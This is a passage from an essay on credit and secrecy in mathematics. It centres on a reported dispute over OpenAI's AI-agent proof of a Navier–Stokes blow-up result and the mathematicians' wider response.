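OpenAI had already been at work for two days. It had divided copies of the model, working as agents, into groups and assigned the groups different versions of each problem, including all four versions of Navier–Stokes. It also gave them some easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one in about 50 hours by proving that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler proof and used Codex to pass the most useful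 ideas between groups.

On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 agents found a smooth force that makes the Navier–Stokes equations blow up. This proves versions C and D. Another model took 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean.

### The talks about authorship

Buckmaster spoke twice on Sunday 6 September with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI and the mathematician he had written to. He says they first told him that the model had simply been given the problem, and that he learned only during the call that a team had been working on it. He says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt after news of his work had reached the company. OpenAI's published account matches his on both points.

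According to Buckmaster, OpenAI made him two offers. Under the first, he and Alpöge could post their Euler result, and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes result a day later. Under the second, Buckmaster alone could write the Navier–Stokes paper after the Euler result was posted, acknowledging that an OpenAI model had solved the problem. He declined both. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports his allegations that Bubeck pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic, and that Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" when Buckmaster threatened to go public.

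OpenAI describes the talks as an attempt to be generous. It says it believed the two had also solved Navier–Stokes, and offered to publish at the same time and recognise that they had come first. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said once the company learned they had only the Euler result, it still offered to let them publish first and to suggest that they receive the prize. He said it would have been difficult to offer an Anthropic employee the same role in rewriting OpenAI's proof, and that Alpöge had not been willing to talk anyway.

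The two accounts conflict less than the tone of the argument suggests. Both say that OpenAI was willing to have Buckmaster as an author but not Alpöge, because of Alpöge's employer.

Buckmaster and Alpöge published their papers on Monday 7 September, before they thought the papers were ready. Buckmaster apologised for the writing, especially in the Euler paper, and blamed outside pressure. OpenAI's announcement came 12 hours after theirs, according to Quanta Magazine.

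OpenAI does not intend to claim the $1 million. Its proof seems to be eligible, but only through what Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* calls a controversial loophole. The loophole is controversial because many mathematicians cared about the version of the problem without a force.

### What OpenAI denies and what remains unknown

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the two mathematicians' work before it was public, and that nobody accessed their user data to solve the problem. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Bubeck said at a press briefing, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof."

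Buckmaster says he is not accusing anyone. He was suspicious because OpenAI had used an outside force, and he knew of almost nobody else working on the problem that way. Altman wrote that the two approaches appeared to differ, which Buckmaster disputes, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*. The approaches to Euler clearly differ, because only one of the proofs needs a force. But Howlett reports that OpenAI's method for Navier–Stokes is similar to the one the two mathematicians were using.

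One innocent explanation for the similarity is that OpenAI's agents could have found the approach where Buckmaster did, in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. The agents could search a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included those papers. The Clay Institute's statement also mentions the force, and OpenAI says it tried every version.

It is harder to settle whether the model learned anything from the mathematicians' sessions in Codex. OpenAI says this is unlikely, but that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" helped improve its models. The timing makes it possible, since the new model's training began nearly two weeks after the Euler breakthrough. Mills notes that OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default and that people with personal accounts can opt out, so the answer may depend on the kind of account and its settings.

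The source of the rumour is also unclear. Altman said it had been on the internet, but Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, looked for it and found nothing online from as early as 1 September (Woit, 2026).

OpenAI has the training records and the prompts, and could let an independent mathematician or auditor examine them. Until it does, outsiders have to rely on one party's account of its own conduct, as they did when Newton's Royal Society judged his dispute with Leibniz.

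### When a rumour is enough to lose a race

A scientist who hears that a rival has solved a problem learns that it can be solved, which may be the most valuable thing to know before deciding whether to attempt it. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), a blog post named after OpenAI's announcement, compares this to computer security. Someone who hears a rumour that a program has an unpublished flaw can now set AI agents to look for it, and the rumour alone may be enough for the agents to find it.

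Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company would gain $100 million in publicity from solving a famous problem, and that an attempt costs $6 million. If the company thinks it has a 3% chance of success, the attempt is worth only $3 million, so it does not try. Then it hears a rumour that somebody has solved the problem using AI. It gives the rumour a one-in-four chance of being true, and if the rumour is true, the company's own chance of success is 50%. Its overall chance is now about 15%, which makes the attempt worth $15 million, ignoring the risk of coming second.

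A doubtful rumour can therefore start a race, as an inaccurate one did in September. But OpenAI began on 1 September because of both the rumour and a much better model, and it might well have tried the same problems within a few weeks without the rumour. It also says that it concentrated on Navier–Stokes because its agents had succeeded with Euler. If so, the rumour affected when OpenAI started more than how it solved the problem.

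Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote on 8 September that identifying promising problems is now the scarce resource in mathematics (Tao, 2026). He worried that mathematicians may do better to keep promising directions to themselves if even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it. He thought this secrecy would reverse centuries of open science.

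The earlier case for sharing may not hold here. In the two-stage example, scientist A did best by publishing when stage one earned 60 and stage two 40. Now suppose that nobody else is working on the problem, but publishing would attract a company with a 90% chance of finishing stage two first. If A publishes, A gets 60 for stage one and can expect only another 4 from stage two, or 64 in all.

If A says nothing and can finish both stages alone, A gets 100 unless the news leaks. With a 20% chance of a leak that would leave A with nothing, secrecy is worth 80 on average, so A keeps quiet. Heesen's proof does not cover rivals who join later.

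However, secrecy is worth less than 64 if the chance of a leak is above 36%, and A should then publish quickly. Fear of AI companies could therefore make mathematicians either more secretive or hastier, depending on how well they can keep a secret. Buckmaster and Alpöge ended up hurrying because of the threat. Three results came out sooner than planned, but in a form that was harder for other mathematicians to use, much like the rushed protein structures.

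Buckmaster and Alpöge would have been safer if they had released their Lean proof on 22 August and explained it later, but they chose not to. Publishing a Lean proof establishes that a result is correct and who had it, so the priority rule now favours publishing one immediately, even if no human can follow it.

### Effort without a scientist

Dasgupta's funder has to guess how hard researchers are working, but OpenAI could measure its agents' effort by counting the 2.7 million messages they sent and the roughly 130 billion tokens they produced while solving Navier–Stokes. The agents also didn't need the prospect of a medal to keep working.

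They did need a great deal of computing power. OpenAI told reporters that the solution had cost millions of dollars. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. OpenAI's own costs could be quite different, because it does not pay list prices and used a more powerful model. Still, $6.5 million would pay 65 postdoctoral researchers $100,000 each for a year, and few mathematics departments could spend that much on one problem.

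A company can improve its chance of winning a race within days by spending more, faster than a professor could hire and train a hundred colleagues. If mathematicians come to expect that companies will win the last stage of every race to solve a famous problem, they will have less reason to work hard on one in the hope of recognition for solving it.

People still did much of the work that led to this result. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach over several years and published it, as Dasgupta hoped recognition would persuade scientists to do. Buckmaster and Alpöge then spent a year extending it with AI. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, divided up the agents and decided when to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. Recognition can still motivate all these people if they receive it.

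The race did more than duplicate work. Within a week it had produced a solution to a problem open for about ninety years. It had also produced an Euler blow-up without a force, which Buckmaster had hoped his own methods might eventually lead to. Society got those results early. The harm is harder to see, and depends on how many people decide not to start or share projects like Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

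### When a company wants the recognition

In Dasgupta's argument, researchers accept recognition in place of money. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on gaining recognition and was willing to give up a $1 million prize. It says its goal was to report on the progress of its models. Such a report can attract customers, investors and staff, so recognition was closer to advertising for OpenAI.

A company that wants to show off its model's power also has a reason to play down human help. One reader of Woit's blog complained that OpenAI will not admit that people guided its proofs, even though a joint proof by people and AI would be a spectacular success for mathematicians. Human authors are tempted to play down what the AI did.

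The authorship talks show how far recognition can get from being a reward for discovery. OpenAI was willing to let Buckmaster write the paper on a proof he had neither found nor seen. It did not want to offer the same role to Alpöge, who had contributed to the earlier work as Buckmaster's partner. In Merton's account, scientists earn recognition by giving their discoveries away. Here a company that owned a proof was deciding who could put their names on it, partly according to who employed them.

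One could make a similar complaint about the two mathematicians. Another reader of Woit's blog thought Buckmaster should have worked with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa instead of using AI to overtake them. But Buckmaster gave them full credit for the idea and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Córdoba told Howlett that he and Martínez-Zoroa were "a little bit in shock" at OpenAI's announcement.

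Omitting such people from a paper hurts their careers as well as their pride. In *The Leiden Declaration*, a blog post about an earlier statement on AI, profbachman explains that a mathematician's standing, grants and promotion depend on attribution, which AI-generated proofs may leave out. A model trained on thousands of papers may use an idea without anyone at the company knowing whose it was.

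Epoch AI, which keeps a list of unsolved mathematical problems, has changed how it credits solutions. It used to credit a solution to AI only if the AI had worked entirely alone, and counted all others as human. On 16 September it added a third label, "human + AI". Epoch AI's *Open Problems* explains that this label is for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI and that AI did not solve by itself. The label allows both to be recognized, but doesn't specify how much of the recognition each should get.

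### A public proof and a private method

OpenAI published both a written proof and the Lean version, so anyone can check the theorem and build on it. The company disclosed far more about the proof than it had about GPT-4.

It did not release the model that found the proof. Its announcement gives the number of agents and outlines how it organised them, and it says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. Other mathematicians therefore cannot repeat the process or learn which parts of it mattered.

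Woit proposed that mathematicians borrow a rule from experimental science. He said anyone who uses AI agents to prove a theorem should explain their method in detail, including which agents and training data they used, what prompts they gave and when. He thought this would help others use the same methods, settle disputes over priority and show whether a result came from human insight or from simply telling a model to solve the problem.

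His readers raised several objections.

- Nobody expects a mathematician to explain where an idea came from. One reader imagined an honest account of years of thought, followed by a sudden inspiration while putting the bins out.
- Prompts are of limited use without the model, and outsiders could not afford to repeat a run that cost millions of dollars.
- Companies have little reason to obey. One reader thought that even a boycott by every academic in the world would barely affect their income.
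- Mathematicians do not follow the rule themselves. According to one reader, Alpöge had not released the prompts behind his own earlier results with Claude.

Woit replied to the first objection by saying that he wanted mathematicians to understand what the new tools can do so that they can decide how to respond, and that he was not asking for reproducibility. That seems a good answer, because a way of organising 10,000 agents is itself a discovery and, unlike a sudden inspiration, can be written down and used again. But the priority rule gives OpenAI no reason to reveal its method. The company gets the recognition for the theorem either way, and its competitors would be the first to benefit from the method.

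Tao complained that companies do not disclose their negative results, so nobody can tell which problems are still too hard for AI. A doctoral student choosing a thesis topic could use that information to avoid problems that a company might solve before the student finishes.

### Letters and recommendations

Mathematicians had started to organise before the dispute. In June a working group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. On 3 September, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He pointed out that the answer would hardly change weather forecasting. Its value lay mostly in what people would learn by finding it.

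On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, made this argument in an open letter, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that a solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. Now, they argued, companies rush to announce solutions without isolating the new ideas or properly citing earlier work. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months before.

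The letter points to a gap in Dasgupta's argument, which treats a discovery as useful once it is public. A public 100-page proof that nobody understands is not yet much use to other mathematicians. Somebody has to spend months making sense of it, and the priority rule offers little recognition for that work. This was tolerable when the discoverer usually understood the proof and had a reason to explain it. If a company's model produces the proof, the people who explain it will need some other reward.

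OpenAI responded to the letter by approaching several mathematicians about an advisory board. According to AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the mathematicians instead set up an independent group with nine unpaid members, based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. One member, Martin Hairer, had also signed the letter. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says the members accepted no restrictions on what they say in public except a duty of confidentiality.

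OpenAI had told the group that its model had produced many more significant results and wanted advice on how to release them. The group asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) came out on 29 September and opened by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use.

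For companies that carry on regardless, the group recommended putting results in independent repositories and being open about how the AI produced them. According to Alonso's (2026) summary in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, it also wanted companies to give mathematicians fair access to the technology and to fund fellowships and conferences to study the results, with outside non-profits managing the money. This funding would directly support the explanatory work that the priority rule leaves unrewarded.

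A week later OpenAI released a repository of over 700 files with solutions to several well-known problems. The Association for Human Mathematics, which a group of mathematicians had launched in September, called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The association's *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accuses OpenAI of ignoring the advisory group's central request.

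The release is weak evidence for that accusation. OpenAI had reported many results by 21 September, before the group asked companies to stop, so it may have been publishing work it had already done. Keeping the results private would not have helped mathematicians, who would have kept working on problems without knowing that OpenAI had solved them.

The association's point about quantity is stronger. If a specialist needs 40 hours to understand each file (an invented figure), 700 files would take 28,000 hours, or 14 years of one person's work. OpenAI would get the recognition at once, while mathematicians would still have to read the files. As with the machine-learning conferences, the effort needed to produce results has fallen much faster than the effort needed to judge them.

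### Secrecy before AI

Mathematicians scooped one another and worked in secret long before this dispute, so if they now become more secretive, they will be extending an existing practice. Peter Shor, known for his work on quantum computing, commented on Woit's blog that he knew of someone who had mentioned a problem and a general approach to a researcher at another university. Soon afterwards, that researcher posted a paper with a similar result, and the first person could do little about it. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem mostly in secret for about seven years before he announced a proof in 1993.

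Shor added that AI companies have much more at stake than an ordinary researcher. They can also catch up faster. A human rival who overheard Buckmaster in August would probably have needed months, which would have left Buckmaster time to finish writing, but OpenAI needed less than four days. Mathematicians can avoid talking to rivals at a conference, but many now do their research with tools that a potential rival owns. Willison asks whether someone who uses ChatGPT to solve part of a Millennium problem might be helping to train a model that finishes it for somebody else.

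Mathematicians can reduce that risk by running an open-weight model on their own university's computers. They would have to accept a weaker model, though, and a rumour could still start a race.

### Signs of a change in behaviour

Nobody seems to have measured whether mathematicians have become more secretive. Tao's warning was a prediction. Сизов's (2026) press report, *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється*, describes mathematicians' fears about Codex but doesn't show that they have stopped using it or discussing their work. Сизов also reports that OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at the California Institute of Technology after researchers there criticised the company, so relations worsened on both sides.

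A meeting at Harvard in October gives better evidence that mathematicians want to change what they reward. It brought together 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends changing academic incentives as the value of different kinds of work shifts, and crediting people for taking part in large collaborations. It also recommends that the profession support databases, exposition and libraries of formal proofs, and includes suggestions departments could use immediately when hiring and reviewing staff.

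Such changes could make sharing safer. A mathematician who earns recognition for posing a good problem or explaining a difficult proof loses less if a company finds the solution first. In the example above, if stage one were worth 85 and stage two 15, publishing stage one would bring A 86.5 on average, compared with 80 for secrecy. But departments would have to judge the quality of an explanation or a research question, which is harder than checking who proved a theorem first.

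In *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era*, Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue (2026) go further and ask mathematicians to stop measuring the worth of their work by the results they produce and the ability they display. A mathematician who managed this would have little to fear from a faster rival and no need to hide a promising idea. But recognition, which Dasgupta thinks makes scientists work and publish, would no longer motivate them, so they would have to do both out of curiosity or a wish to help other people understand.
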